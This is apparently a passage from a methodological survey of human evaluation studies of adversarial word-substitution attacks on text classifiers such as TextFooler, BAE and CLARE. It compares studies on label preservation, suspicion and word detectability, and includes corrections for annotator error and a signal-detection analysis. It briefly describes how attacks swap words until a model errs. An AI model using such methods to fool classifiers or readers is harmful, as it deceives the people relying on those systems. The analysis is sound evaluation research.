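None of these criteria requires strict indistinguishability. Changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" could satisfy all of them, although anyone comparing the two versions would see the extra letter. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), the journal version of the suspicion study, states that side-by-side indistinguishability is "generally not possible with text".

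Closeness does not test for indistinguishability, though it may seem the nearest equivalent because annotators compare both texts. Its best score means "very close", not "identical", and the coloured words show annotators every change before they start comparing.

If people could not tell x' from x, they would give both the same label, find the same meaning in both, and suspect both equally often. They might still suspect x' more often than a fixed limit ε_ns allows, because some originals already look odd and the limit does not depend on the original.

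In the table, "in isolation" means that the criterion tests whether a change goes unnoticed by readers who have only the altered text.

| Criterion | Question put to readers | Do they see the original? | Condition it approximates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | No | Label condition, tested directly |
| Meaning preservation | Do the changes preserve the original meaning? | Yes | Label condition, if the label depends on meaning |
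| Similarity of source meaning, in Michel and colleagues | How similar are the meanings of these two sentences? | Yes | Label condition, with the correct translation in place of a label |
| Overlap | None; a program compares the characters | Not applicable | Indistinguishability, by appearance |
| Grammaticality | Does the text contain errors, or did the changes introduce any? | No for the first question, yes for the second | Indistinguishability, through one possible clue |
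| Clarity of meaning | How clear is the meaning? | No | Indistinguishability, through one possible clue |
| Suspicion, yes or no | Is this text real or computer-altered? | No | Indistinguishability, in isolation |
| Suspicion, graded | How confident are you that a human or a computer is responsible? | No | Indistinguishability, in isolation |
| Detectability | Which words have changed? | No | Indistinguishability, in isolation and word by word |
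| Closeness | How close is the altered text to the original? | Yes, with changes in colour | Indistinguishability, as a matter of degree |

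## How do annotators check that people still give the same label?

Annotators can test directly whether an altered text keeps its label by reading the text and labeling it themselves. The result depends on which texts they read, which label counts as the original and how the researchers combine the answers. For film reviews alone, the published share of altered texts that keep their label ranges from about half to more than 90%.

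### The labelling protocol

Researchers first take a random sample of the attack's successes, because those are the texts on which they claim the model erred. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) started with 1.5 million successful alterations and drew 30 for each combination of attack, model and dataset.

Researchers then mix in unaltered texts as a baseline, in random order and without marking which are which. If annotators knew that a program had altered a text, they might try to work out what the text originally said and label that instead.

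No annotator should see both versions of the same text. Someone who has just called the "riveting" film review positive will recognise the "baffling" version and may repeat the first answer to be consistent.

Sentiment studies often make annotators choose between "positive" and "negative", so even a text that makes no sense gets a label. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), which tests reading comprehension, instead lets annotators leave the answer blank if they think the text doesn't answer the question. Two annotators work on each altered passage, and a third settles their disagreements.

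Each text needs labels from several annotators, because very different results can produce the same overall percentage. Suppose ten annotators label 100 altered texts and 72% of their answers match the original labels. They may all have given 72 texts the original label and the other 28 the opposite label, which means the attack changed 28 labels. Or each text may have received about seven matching answers out of ten, so the majority still gives every text its original label. Researchers therefore take a majority vote on each text and compare the result with the original label.

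### Which label counts as the original one?

Annotators' labels for the adversarial example can be compared with either the dataset's label for the original or the label people give the original. The label condition, h(x') = h(x), refers to the label people give. The two labels for the original usually agree, but the choice between them matters when they don't.

A dataset may label a snippet positive when most readers find it negative. This can happen with the Rotten Tomatoes snippets, because a favourable review may contain a critical sentence. If readers also find the altered snippet negative, the label condition holds, but comparing their label with the dataset's counts the text as invalid. If the alteration makes the snippet sound positive, the condition fails, but the same comparison counts the text as valid.

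The definition in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) requires people to give the altered text the same label as the original. To measure this, researchers have to collect people's labels for the originals too, as *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* does with three workers per text.

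The dataset already supplies a label for each original text, and researchers can check how well those labels agree with people's judgement. Mozes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the recorded labels of their unaltered film reviews and people's average ratings. For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues tested their workers on 100 unaltered sentences from film reviews. Individual workers matched the recorded label 89.2% of the time, and their majority vote matched it 95.0% of the time. In the remaining 5%, most workers disagreed with the dataset, so adding more workers would probably not have helped much.

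### Counting answers, ties and neutral ratings

Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers and asked whether each was positive or negative. They report that 92.3% of the responses matched the sentiment of the original. Because this is a share of responses, we can't tell from it how many of the 100 reviews a majority would have labelled differently. Some of the 7.7% of responses that didn't match may be mistakes the volunteers would also have made on the originals, but we can't check this because the paper reports no labels for unaltered reviews.

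Their panel was large for a paper that presents an attack. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used four evaluators, who judged, among other things, whether texts were sensitive or toxic.

Some studies collect ratings on a scale and must decide how to treat neutral texts. Asthana and colleagues had five workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5. A text kept its label only if the median rating was on the original side of 3, so a neutral median counted as a lost label. Mozes and colleagues used the mean rating and excluded the 80 texts that scored exactly 3.0.

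These rules can give different results. If annotators find that 50 of 100 altered reviews keep their original sentiment, 30 have become neutral and 20 have reversed, Asthana and colleagues' rule gives a validity of 50%. Leaving out the neutral reviews gives 50 out of 70, or 71%. Neither rule is wrong, because a review that has become neutral has lost its original label, but if the only permitted labels are "positive" and "negative", the model's new answer isn't clearly correct either.

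Asthana and colleagues found that 67.6% of the altered texts kept their label. The share ranged from 48.3% to 52.4% across their three sentiment datasets and from 80.7% to 81.3% across three datasets of abusive comments. They don't test why abusive comments keep their label more often, but an abusive comment may contain several insults, so changing one may not make it civil. A short review's label may depend on a single word, as when one attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic".

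### When people make the alterations themselves

Mozes and colleagues asked 43 online workers to make a model change its answer by replacing single words in film reviews, as an attack program does. The workers saw the model's new prediction after each attempt and were told to preserve the meaning and keep the grammar correct. They changed the model's answer on 48.8% of 170 reviews. The researchers also ran four automated attacks on the same reviews, then had other people rate the sentiment of all the altered texts, with an average of 3.55 ratings per text.

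Of the workers' altered reviews that changed the model's answer, 58% kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for the automated attacks. Among the workers' altered reviews that failed to change the model's answer, 90% kept the original sentiment. Two of the automated attacks had a smaller gap in the same direction, with 86% of successful alterations and 98% of unsuccessful ones keeping the original sentiment for one attack, and 82% and 97% for the other.

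A likely reason is that the model was good at its task. It classified 93.8% of unaltered test reviews correctly, so it would often change its answer when the sentiment really changed. Leaving aside neutral ratings, the percentages imply that about 44 of the workers' 170 altered reviews had lost their original sentiment. The model changed its answer on about 35 of these (80%), but on only about 48 of the 126 that kept their sentiment (38%). A search for alterations that change the model's answer therefore tends to find ones that also change the correct answer. Annotators have to label the attack's successes, because a sample of everything the program tried would make the attack look more valid than it is.

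People may have given these reviews the same labels after the changes because the reviews were long. TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "one of the neatest movies i ve ever seen", but people still gave the altered review an average rating of 1.0, the most negative score possible. The review still opens with disbelief that big stars would take part in such a film, and the raters also saw the rest of it.

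### A survey of 378 readers and nine attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues carried out a larger survey, using texts of at most 50 words. They ran nine word-substitution attacks on models trained on IMDB, Yelp and the Rotten Tomatoes snippets, and obtained 25,283 successful alterations. They grouped these by the share of words changed, in bands of five percentage points up to 40%, and took up to 50 texts for each attack in each band. Light and heavy alterations therefore have similar weight in the sample, even if the attacks normally produce more of one than the other.

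The researchers recruited 178 participants through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks, and paid 200 others through Prolific, an online survey platform. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts, shown one at a time in shuffled order. The unaltered texts were never the originals of the altered ones. The researchers didn't tell participants how the program chose its replacement words.

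Participants gave unaltered texts the dataset's label 88.78% of the time and altered texts 71.86% of the time, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The rate for altered texts depended heavily on the attack. It was 55.4% for both BAE and CLARE, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 87.5% for IGA. For four attacks, the rate was above 80% and did not differ significantly from the rate for unaltered texts.

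BAE and CLARE both use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding sentence. This may explain their low scores, because "superb" and "dreadful" fit equally well into "The acting is ...".

Participants with limited, professional and native English had nearly the same rates (72.4%, 72.6% and 70.7%). The researchers also found no correlation between validity and the share of words changed. Replacing a single important word can be enough to change the label.

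The 71.86% is a share of individual answers, like Alzantot and colleagues' figure. The participants gave 1,656 labels to altered texts drawn from a pool of 3,168, too few labels to take a vote on each text.

### What the ten per cent in Adversarial GLUE measures

Wang and colleagues used annotators to filter a benchmark, a standard set of test items on which researchers compare models. They applied attacks to five language tasks and had five workers label each altered text that reached them. A text stayed in the benchmark if at least four workers gave it the original label. They report that only around 10% of the generated texts met this standard, and conclude that about 90% either change the meaning or mislead annotators.

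That conclusion doesn't follow, because automatic filters removed most of the texts before any annotator saw them. Each text had been generated to fool one of three models, and the filters discarded it if it didn't also fool the other two. They also discarded texts from word-level attacks if more than 15% of the words had changed. A text could fail either test even if people would still give it the same label. The table gives averages for five word-level attacks, including one that misspells words. The last column is the share that passed divided by the share that annotators saw.

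| Task | Generated texts that reached annotators | Generated texts that passed | Pass rate among texts annotators saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 22.5% | 10.4% | 47% |
| Entailment, two labels | 22.6% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 15.3% | 5.0% | 32% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 17.9% | 5.4% | 30% |
| Entailment, three labels | 19.3% | 5.6% | 29% |

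Of the film-review sentences that annotators checked, nearly half passed. 36% failed because the annotators disagreed too much for any label to get four votes, and about half as many (17.5%) failed because at least four annotators agreed on a label different from the original.

Four votes out of five is also a demanding standard for an unaltered text. If each worker independently gives the recorded label with a probability of 0.892, the chance of at least four matching votes is

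5 × 0.892⁴ × 0.108 + 0.892⁵ ≈ 0.91

About 9% of unaltered sentences would therefore fail. A strict rule makes sense for a benchmark, where a doubtful label would unfairly penalise a model, but the rule's pass rate underestimates how many examples are valid.

### Correcting for annotators' mistakes

The gap between altered and unaltered texts can be used to estimate how many labels an attack really changed. Let v be the true validity and e the probability that a participant's answer differs from the correct human label. In a task with two labels, an answer can match the reference in two ways. Either the text is valid and the participant labels it correctly, or the text now has the opposite label and the participant makes a mistake. The expected share of matching answers, a, is

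a = v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e

Solving for v gives

v = (a − e) / (1 − 2e)

In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, e is 1 − 0.8878 = 0.1122 and a is 0.7186, so estimated validity is 0.6064 / 0.7756, or about 78%. If a paper reports 900 successes in 1,000 attempts and its attack has the same validity, about 704 of those successes are valid, and the success rate falls from 90% to about 70%. Without the correction, the estimate would be about 647 valid successes.

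Some of the 11.22% may come from wrong labels in the dataset rather than participants' mistakes. Both have the same effect in the formula, because either one turns a match into a mismatch or vice versa.

| Attack | Answers that match the dataset's label | Corrected estimate of validity |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 57% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 57% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 67% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 77% |
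| PWWS | 74.8% | 82% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 94% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 96% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 97% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 98% |

The correction is largest for the attacks with the highest scores, since ordinary annotator error could explain most of their mismatches. It hardly changes the scores of BAE and CLARE, whose match rates are close to 50%, because a match rate of 50% implies a validity of 50% at any error rate.

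The error rate has to come from the same study. With an error rate of 0.1122, the formula turns Alzantot and colleagues' 92.3% into an impossible validity of 105%. Under the formula's assumptions, their volunteers' error rate can't have been above 7.7%.

The correction also assumes that participants make mistakes equally often on altered and unaltered texts, and that they mistake positive for negative as often as the reverse. Awkward wording probably makes altered texts harder to label. If participants mislabeled 20% of the altered texts, the estimate would rise from 78% to 86%.

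Another assumption is that every invalid text now has the opposite label, although some may have no clear label at all. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a manual check in which 7% of an attack's texts preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. The check covered one dataset, and almost all of the texts targeted a model trained to resist attacks, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But some attacks clearly do produce nonsense. If every invalid text in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey were nonsense and participants guessed its label, half of those guesses would match the reference. The estimate would then be

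v = (a − 0.5) / (0.5 − e) = 0.2186 / 0.3878 ≈ 56%

In that case only about 507 of the 900 successes would be valid. The uncorrected figure is higher because lucky guesses would have inflated it.

Wang and colleagues' data suggest that the assumptions behind the 78% don't hold in general. If every altered text had a clear label and annotators made no more mistakes than usual, they would agree with one another about as often as on unaltered texts, even where the attack had reversed the label. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.738 for unaltered film-review sentences but averaged 0.26 for altered ones before annotators filtered them, so many of the altered sentences must have been hard to label or had no clear label.

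The 78% is therefore a rough estimate that could be off in either direction. Collecting several labels for each text would make it more reliable, because they would show whether most people give the text a different label or people can't agree on one. Dyrmishi and colleagues' single percentage combines these two cases.

### The same label does not mean that nobody noticed

In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020) showed pairs of original and altered reviews to 34 students and researchers with a background in computer science. They asked for a label for each text and report that 94% of users gave both texts in a pair the same label. They took this to mean that the changes were "unperceivable". In the abstract, they go further and state that 94% of the time, users could not distinguish the original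 text from the altered one.

The label question didn't ask users to tell the texts apart. Indistinguishable texts must get the same label, but users can also give the same label to texts that are clearly different. With only two labels, any two favourable reviews get the same one, even if they share no words. One alteration changes "A taut, intelligent psychological drama" to "A taut, sensible psychological drama", which is visibly different but still positive.

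The study's other results also contradict the abstract's claim that users couldn't distinguish the texts 94% of the time. When the researchers asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, 85% of users said yes. The other 15% presumably saw a difference in meaning and so could tell the texts apart. If the abstract's claim were true, at most 6% of answers could have reported a difference.

The 94% figure is only weak evidence that people still give the same label, because each user saw both versions together while labelling them and may have wanted to be consistent.

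People can give an altered text the same label as the original and still notice the change. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave texts altered by IGA the dataset's label almost as often as they did unaltered texts, but they suspected that a computer had altered 59.1% of the IGA texts.

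## How do annotators check whether a change is noticeable?

Researchers can test whether readers notice a change by showing them one text at a time and asking whether it is real or altered, by asking them to point out the altered words, or by giving them two texts to compare. A comparison measures either how large the change looks to someone who sees both the original and the altered text, or which of two altered versions looks more natural.

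### Real or altered?

Morris and colleagues showed online workers film-review snippets, half of them originals and half altered by TextFooler, and asked, "Is this text real or computer-altered?" The workers gave 2,000 answers. The researchers left out full-length reviews because those take too long to judge.

| | Called real | Called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 814 | 186 |
| Altered texts | 430 | 570 |

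The workers were right in 814 + 570 = 1,384 cases, an accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. They leaned towards answering "real" (62.2% of the time) and so missed 43% of the altered texts. When they called a text altered, they were right 75.4% of the time.

The 69.2% covers both original and altered texts. Tonni and colleagues describe it as the share that workers "correctly nominated" as suspicious, but the workers suspected 57.0% of the altered texts. The mistake is easy to make because Morris and colleagues report the 69.2% under the heading "Non-suspicion %".

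Morris and colleagues repeated the test with a stricter version of TextFooler, which accepts only closer synonyms and rejects new grammatical errors. Workers' accuracy fell to 58.8%. The researchers don't say how the workers' mistakes were divided between originals and altered texts. If workers again suspected 18.6% of the originals, they must have suspected 36.2% of the altered texts, still about twice the rate.

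The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave a similar result. Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. They therefore recognised 78.57% of the originals as human-written, which gives an average accuracy of about 69.5% across the two groups.

This average is called balanced accuracy. A reader who gives the same answer for every text scores 50%, whatever share of the texts is altered. With ordinary accuracy, a reader who calls every text altered scores 80% if four texts in five are altered.

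### Separating sensitivity from a readiness to say "altered"

The share of altered texts that readers suspect is hard to interpret alone, because it depends partly on how readily they suspect any text. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that participants with professional English suspected 64.6% of altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for people with limited English. They conclude that the professional group detected altered text more accurately, but that group may simply have been more suspicious in general. Comparing how often each group suspected original texts would show whether it was.

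Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two explanations. It assumes that every text strikes a reader as odd to some degree, and that the reader says "altered" when the oddness passes a personal cut-off. Altered texts are odder on average, but the two groups overlap. If oddness follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

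d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered texts that readers suspect, and the false-alarm rate is the share of originals that they suspect. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. For Dyrmishi and colleagues,

d' = z(0.6033) − z(0.2143) ≈ 0.26 + 0.79 = 1.05

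The answers Morris and colleagues collected give a d' of 1.07. At a d' of 0, readers can't tell altered texts from originals. At 1.05, a reader who sees one altered text and one original should pick out the altered one about 77% of the time.

The two studies' results are also similar for TextFooler, the only attack they both tested. Participants in the larger survey suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, which gives a d' of 1.08 when calculated with the survey's overall false-alarm rate.

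These values are averages over texts that differ greatly. In the first study, one snippet about a film ends with "something really rather special", and TextFooler changed "special" to "singular". One worker in ten suspected the original, and one in ten suspected the altered version. Five in ten suspected another snippet, "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue", both before and after TextFooler altered it. An average d' of about 1 can therefore include many changes that almost nobody notices.

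### How sure are readers?

Tonni and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with their five-point scale, on which higher scores mean more suspicion. They used 603 film-review snippets, each in its original form and in four altered versions. Online workers rated these in batches of 50, plus three extra sentences to check that the workers were paying attention. No batch contained two versions of the same snippet.

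| Texts | Average suspicion score |
|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 |
| Altered by Alzantot and colleagues' attack | 2.23 |
| Altered by TextFooler | 2.24 |
| Altered by an attack that misspells words | 2.55 |
| Altered by BAE | 2.68 |

All the averages are below 3, the score for "uncertain", so readers leaned towards a human author even for altered texts.

The workers often disagreed about individual texts. Three workers rated each of 315 texts, and all three gave the same score to only 43. On average, a score differed from the median of the three by 0.61 points. This figure would be 0 if the workers always agreed and 1.33 if they disagreed as much as possible. Three of the researchers' colleagues, all native English speakers, disagreed about as much (0.65). A single rating is therefore weak evidence about one text, although the average of several hundred ratings is much steadier.

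The rows for Tonni and colleagues below come from their published counts, with a different cut-off in each.

| Study and rule for "suspected" | Altered texts suspected | Originals suspected | Balanced accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, yes or no | 57.0% | 18.6% | 69.2% | 1.07 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, yes or no | 60.3% | 21.4% | 69.5% | 1.05 |
| Tonni and colleagues, score of 2 or more | 70.6% | 61.2% | 54.7% | 0.26 |
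| Tonni and colleagues, 3 or more | 35.9% | 23.5% | 56.2% | 0.36 |
| Tonni and colleagues, 4 or more | 27.0% | 17.1% | 55.0% | 0.34 |
| Tonni and colleagues, 5 only | 8.9% | 3.3% | 52.8% | 0.49 |

Tonni and colleagues note that if every score above 1 counts as suspicion, their result for altered texts comes closer to the 60.3% in the earlier survey. But under the same rule, 61.2% of their originals also count as suspicious, compared with 21.4% in that survey. At every cut-off, their raters were much worse at telling altered texts from originals than the participants in the other two studies.

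They also trained a program to predict the scores. It averages the outputs of two models. One takes the text as input, and the other takes 322 numerical features, such as the share of altered words, the results of two grammar checkers and a suspicion score from GPT-4. On the 315 texts with three ratings, the program's predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the median rating, so they account for about 27% of its variation. The correlation was highest for original texts (0.50) and lowest for BAE's texts (0.15), although readers found BAE's texts the most suspicious.

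A simpler version of the program, trained only on ratings of the original texts, predicted readers' suspicion better overall than versions trained on texts from any single attack. This suggests that readers react partly to odd wording in general, which human authors also produce.

### Which words changed?

A reader may suspect an altered text because of a word that was already in the original. Asking readers to point out the words they find suspicious helps to test whether they are reacting to the alteration.

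Dyrmishi and colleagues let participants mark any number of words, and the participants found 45.28% of the altered ones. The paper presents this as the share people can detect in adversarial text generally, but participants marked words only in texts they suspected. The figure therefore excludes the roughly 40% of altered texts that participants took for human writing. If the altered words in those texts count as missed, the share falls to about 27%.

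Free marking has another weakness. A reader who marks every word finds all the altered ones, so researchers also need to count the unaltered words that readers mark.

When participants had to mark exactly as many words as the attack had changed, they found 52.38% of the changed words, and 47.62% of their marks were on unaltered words. Knowing the number may have helped, but this task also included texts that participants might not have suspected were altered, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure how much it helped.

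The last column of the table estimates how many altered words participants would have found by marking words at random. The estimate uses the number of texts in each five-point band of altered words and assumes that every text lies in the middle of its band.

| Attack | Altered texts suspected | Altered words found, free marking | Altered words found, number given | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
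| FGA | 46.5% | 47.5% | 46.3% | 12% |
| BAE | 50.6% | 35.1% | 45.3% | 25% |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 45.4% | 39.4% | 19% |
| IGA | 59.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 13% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 45.0% | 54.7% | 24% |
| BERTAttack | 63.9% | 30.3% | 44.3% | 24% |
| Kuleshov | 63.9% | 57.6% | 65.9% | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 50.3% | 63.7% | 25% |
| PSO | 68.5% | 46.7% | 54.7% | 26% |
| All | 60.3% | 45.3% | 52.4% | 23% |

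Participants did better than guessing on every attack, so the altered words themselves were often noticeable. The FGA and IGA attacks change at most 20% of the words, so the altered words are harder to find by guessing. Participants still found 57.8% of the words IGA altered, more than four times the rate expected from guessing.

Annotators can suspect that a text was altered without being able to find the altered words. Participants suspected BERTAttack's texts as often as Kuleshov's but found far fewer of the altered words. One possible reason is that a replacement can make the rest of a sentence hard to follow, so a reader notices a problem but can't tell where it is.

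### What makes a text look altered?

In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants were much more likely to suspect altered texts that they found unclear. They suspected 86.8% of those whose meaning they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is only slightly above the rate for original texts as a whole. They also suspected texts more often when the attack had changed a larger share of the words, but they did not find a larger share of the altered words.

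Dyrmishi and colleagues report a puzzling result: participants suspected altered texts less often when they saw grammatical errors in them (44.6%) than when they saw none (73.0%). The researchers conclude that grammar doesn't explain suspicion.

The analysis may have reversed the answers. Participants answered the question "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so a "yes" meant that they saw no errors. If the analysis counted each "yes" as an error, participants actually suspected the ungrammatical texts more often, as one would expect.

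A reversal would explain two other odd results. CLARE's texts had the most reported errors when participants saw them alone but the fewest when they also saw the originals, and BERTAttack's showed the opposite pattern. Participants also reported fewer errors in heavily altered texts, although a grammar checker found more. These patterns make the paper's conclusion about grammar unreliable, though they don't prove that the answers were reversed.

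### Comparing two texts

Attentive readers can always find the change when they have both versions, so researchers usually ask annotators how large the difference is, as Tonni and colleagues did with their closeness ratings.

Similarity ratings need a reference point, because people don't always give identical texts the top score. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) had workers rate pairs of identical texts as a control in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Suppose workers give identical pairs an average similarity of 4.6 out of 5 and altered pairs 4.3. Only 0.3 points of the altered pairs' 0.7-point shortfall can then be due to the alteration. If identical and altered pairs scored the same, the workers either found the changes negligible or didn't read closely enough to see them.

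An annotator who skims two long texts may take them for the same text. Meng and Wattenhofer's attack, for example, replaces words with dictionary synonyms, such as "tedious" with "wordy", and changes only about 3% of the words in film reviews that average 258 words. Including identical pairs in the study helps to reveal skimming only if the study also includes pairs with an obvious difference, which a careless annotator would rate as very similar too.

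Researchers can also ask which of two texts looks more natural. Readers have to choose one, so a general reluctance to call texts altered doesn't affect the result. Tonni and colleagues used this design to test a version of TextFooler that rejects any alteration their program gives a high suspicion score. They picked 23 snippets for which the ordinary TextFooler's version had a high predicted suspicion score, showed five workers both altered versions of each, and asked which one a human appeared to have written.

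The majority chose the version with the suspicion limit in 18 of the 23 pairs. If workers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Other workers rated the texts one at a time, giving an average suspicion score of 2.26 with the limit and 2.61 without it. The limit made some particularly suspicious texts look more natural. The experiment does not show that readers would mistake these texts for originals, because neither text in a pair was an original.

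### The effect of warning readers

Participants in these studies expected a program to have replaced some of the words, which people reading a review online don't normally expect. Morris and colleagues mentioned computer alteration in their question. Dyrmishi and colleagues defined an altered text as one in which a program had replaced some words with others. Tonni and colleagues told workers that an algorithm had changed characters or words in some of the texts to fool another computer system.

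A warning could lead readers to call a text altered on weaker evidence, so they would suspect more originals too. It could also make them read more closely and so get better at telling altered texts from originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues' questionnaire may have further encouraged close reading, because participants had to judge each text's grammar and clarity just before they said who had written it.

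Tonni and colleagues tested whether telling workers how common altered texts were would change their ratings. Four-fifths of the texts were altered, but the researchers didn't tell workers this in the main study. In a smaller survey with 750 ratings, they correctly told workers that most of the texts were altered. The average score rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered texts and from 2.05 to 2.42 for originals. Workers became more suspicious of both, but no better at telling them apart. The gap shrank from 0.37 to 0.22 points, although this may be due to chance, as only 151 of the ratings were for originals. When the researchers falsely told workers that altered texts were in the minority, suspicion fell slightly.

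Both groups in this experiment knew that some texts were altered, so it can't show how often unwarned readers would notice. The published suspicion rates are probably too high for such readers, on both original and altered texts. A study could measure this by giving readers another reason to read the texts, such as choosing a film, and asking only afterwards whether anything had seemed odd.

### Why failing to find a difference proves little

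A study may find no significant difference between altered texts and originals simply because it is too small. Suppose readers can tell them apart with a true accuracy of 60%. Slightly more than half of the time, a study with 100 independent judgements, tested at the usual 5% level, would fail to show that readers do better than guessing.

Tonni and colleagues' statistical test grouped the texts from TextFooler and from Alzantot and colleagues' attack with the originals, because the differences in average rating were just short of significant at the 5% level, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.07. Differences this large would still be fairly unusual if the true averages were equal, so the result is not evidence that readers found these texts as natural as the originals.

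To support a claim that readers can't tell the texts apart, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin that they consider negligible, such as 5 percentage points on either side of 50%. The test then has to reject two possibilities, that the true accuracy is 55% or more and that it is 45% or less. If readers really are guessing, the number of independent judgements that gives the test an 80% chance of success is

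n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 860

The value 1.645 comes from testing each limit at the 5% level. The value 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failure on each side, which leaves the 80% chance of success. With 860 judgements, the study succeeds only if the observed accuracy is between about 47.8% and 52.2%.

Repeated judgements of the same text are not fully independent, because a text that one reader finds odd will often seem odd to others. If ten people judge each text and the correctness of their answers to the same text has a correlation of only 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many judgements as it would if they were independent, or about 1,630. Several answers from the same person cause a similar problem.

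On an even mix of altered and original texts, a margin of 5 points above chance allows 55% accuracy, which readers could reach by suspecting 30% of the altered texts and 20% of the originals. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would limit the gap between those two rates to 5 points but require four times as many judgements, about 3,430 if they are independent.

The result of a successful equivalence test would also apply only to readers, texts and instructions like those in the study. None of the three single-text studies comes close to passing such a test for altered texts as a whole, because each found a clear difference.

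### Alterations written by language models

Choosing replacement words with a language model, as BERTAttack, BAE and CLARE do, doesn't reliably keep readers from noticing the changes. When Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants how many words had changed, participants found 39.4% to 45.3% of the words these three attacks had altered, the lowest shares for any attack tested. Participants still suspected 50.6% to 63.9% of the texts the three attacks produced. In Tonni and colleagues' ratings, BAE's texts were the most suspicious.

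A model can also rewrite a whole sentence or passage instead of replacing individual words. Tonni and colleagues excluded such attacks, partly because some change the style too much for the situations they had in mind, for example by turning a review into biblical language. Their results, like those of the other two studies, come from older attacks that change individual letters or words. A fluent rewrite by a recent model need not contain the isolated odd words that participants picked out here, but readers might still suspect it because of its style. To measure that, a study would also have to record how often readers suspect human-written originals.

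## Why did human studies of the same attack reach different verdicts?

Four groups of researchers have asked people about texts altered by TextFooler, and their conclusions seem hard to reconcile. Jin and colleagues, who built the attack, concluded that people see only a small difference between the altered texts and the originals. Morris and colleagues found that the changes often fail to preserve the meaning. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, most readers found the altered texts suspicious but still labelled them almost as accurately as unaltered ones. Tonni and colleagues asked people to rate how close the altered texts are to the originals, and the average ratings fell near the middle of the scale.

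### The attack and its settings

TextFooler replaces a text's most important words with near neighbours until the model makes a mistake. Each replacement must pass its part-of-speech and sentence-similarity checks. It skips very common words such as "the" and "when" because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

The four groups may have judged texts made with different settings. Jin and colleagues write that a replacement must have a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word, but Morris and colleagues give the attack's threshold as 0.5, which lets in looser synonyms. TextFooler's sentence check is also ambiguous. Jin and colleagues describe comparing each new version with the original text, but their pseudocode compares it with the version before it. If the attack follows the pseudocode, a text can lose a little meaning at every step and still pass every check.

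### The label results agree

Jin and colleagues mixed 100 altered film-review snippets with their originals and asked two judges to label them. The labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for 100 entailment pairs. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 85.9% of 192 answers about TextFooler's texts matched the dataset's label.

With samples this small, chance could explain the difference. If 92 of 100 snippets keep their label, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's overall rate runs from about 85% to 96%. For the 192 survey answers, it runs from about 80% to 90%. If the true rates were equal, samples of these sizes would differ by six points or more about one time in ten.

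The two figures also compare people's labels with different things. Jin and colleagues compared people's labels for the altered text with people's labels for the original, and a judge who saw both versions may have remembered their first answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared people's labels with the dataset's, and their participants agreed with the dataset on only 88.78% of unaltered reviews. Agreement on TextFooler's texts was just 2.9 points lower.

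The survey's texts were also more heavily altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled evenly across bands of up to 40% of words changed, so the TextFooler texts that participants labelled had roughly 27% of their words replaced, compared with about 15% in Jin and colleagues' attack on snippets. Even so, the sentiment usually stayed the same.

Replacing a word may change an entailment label more easily than a sentiment label. Jin and colleagues give the example of a caption about a kid in a red hat who is running, followed by "a kid is running". If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence, the correct answer changes from entailment to neutral. The same replacement in a film review would rarely affect the sentiment.

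### The meaning results do not

All four groups also showed judges the altered text together with its original. The last column of the table converts each average to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) so that the results can be compared. This conversion assumes that the steps on each scale are equally large.

| Study | Texts | What judges rated | Average | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Film snippets | Similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
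| Jin and colleagues | Entailment pairs | The same | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Morris and colleagues | Film snippets | Meaning preserved, 1 to 5 | 3.37 | 0.59 |
| Morris and colleagues | Full film reviews | The same | 3.41 | 0.60 |
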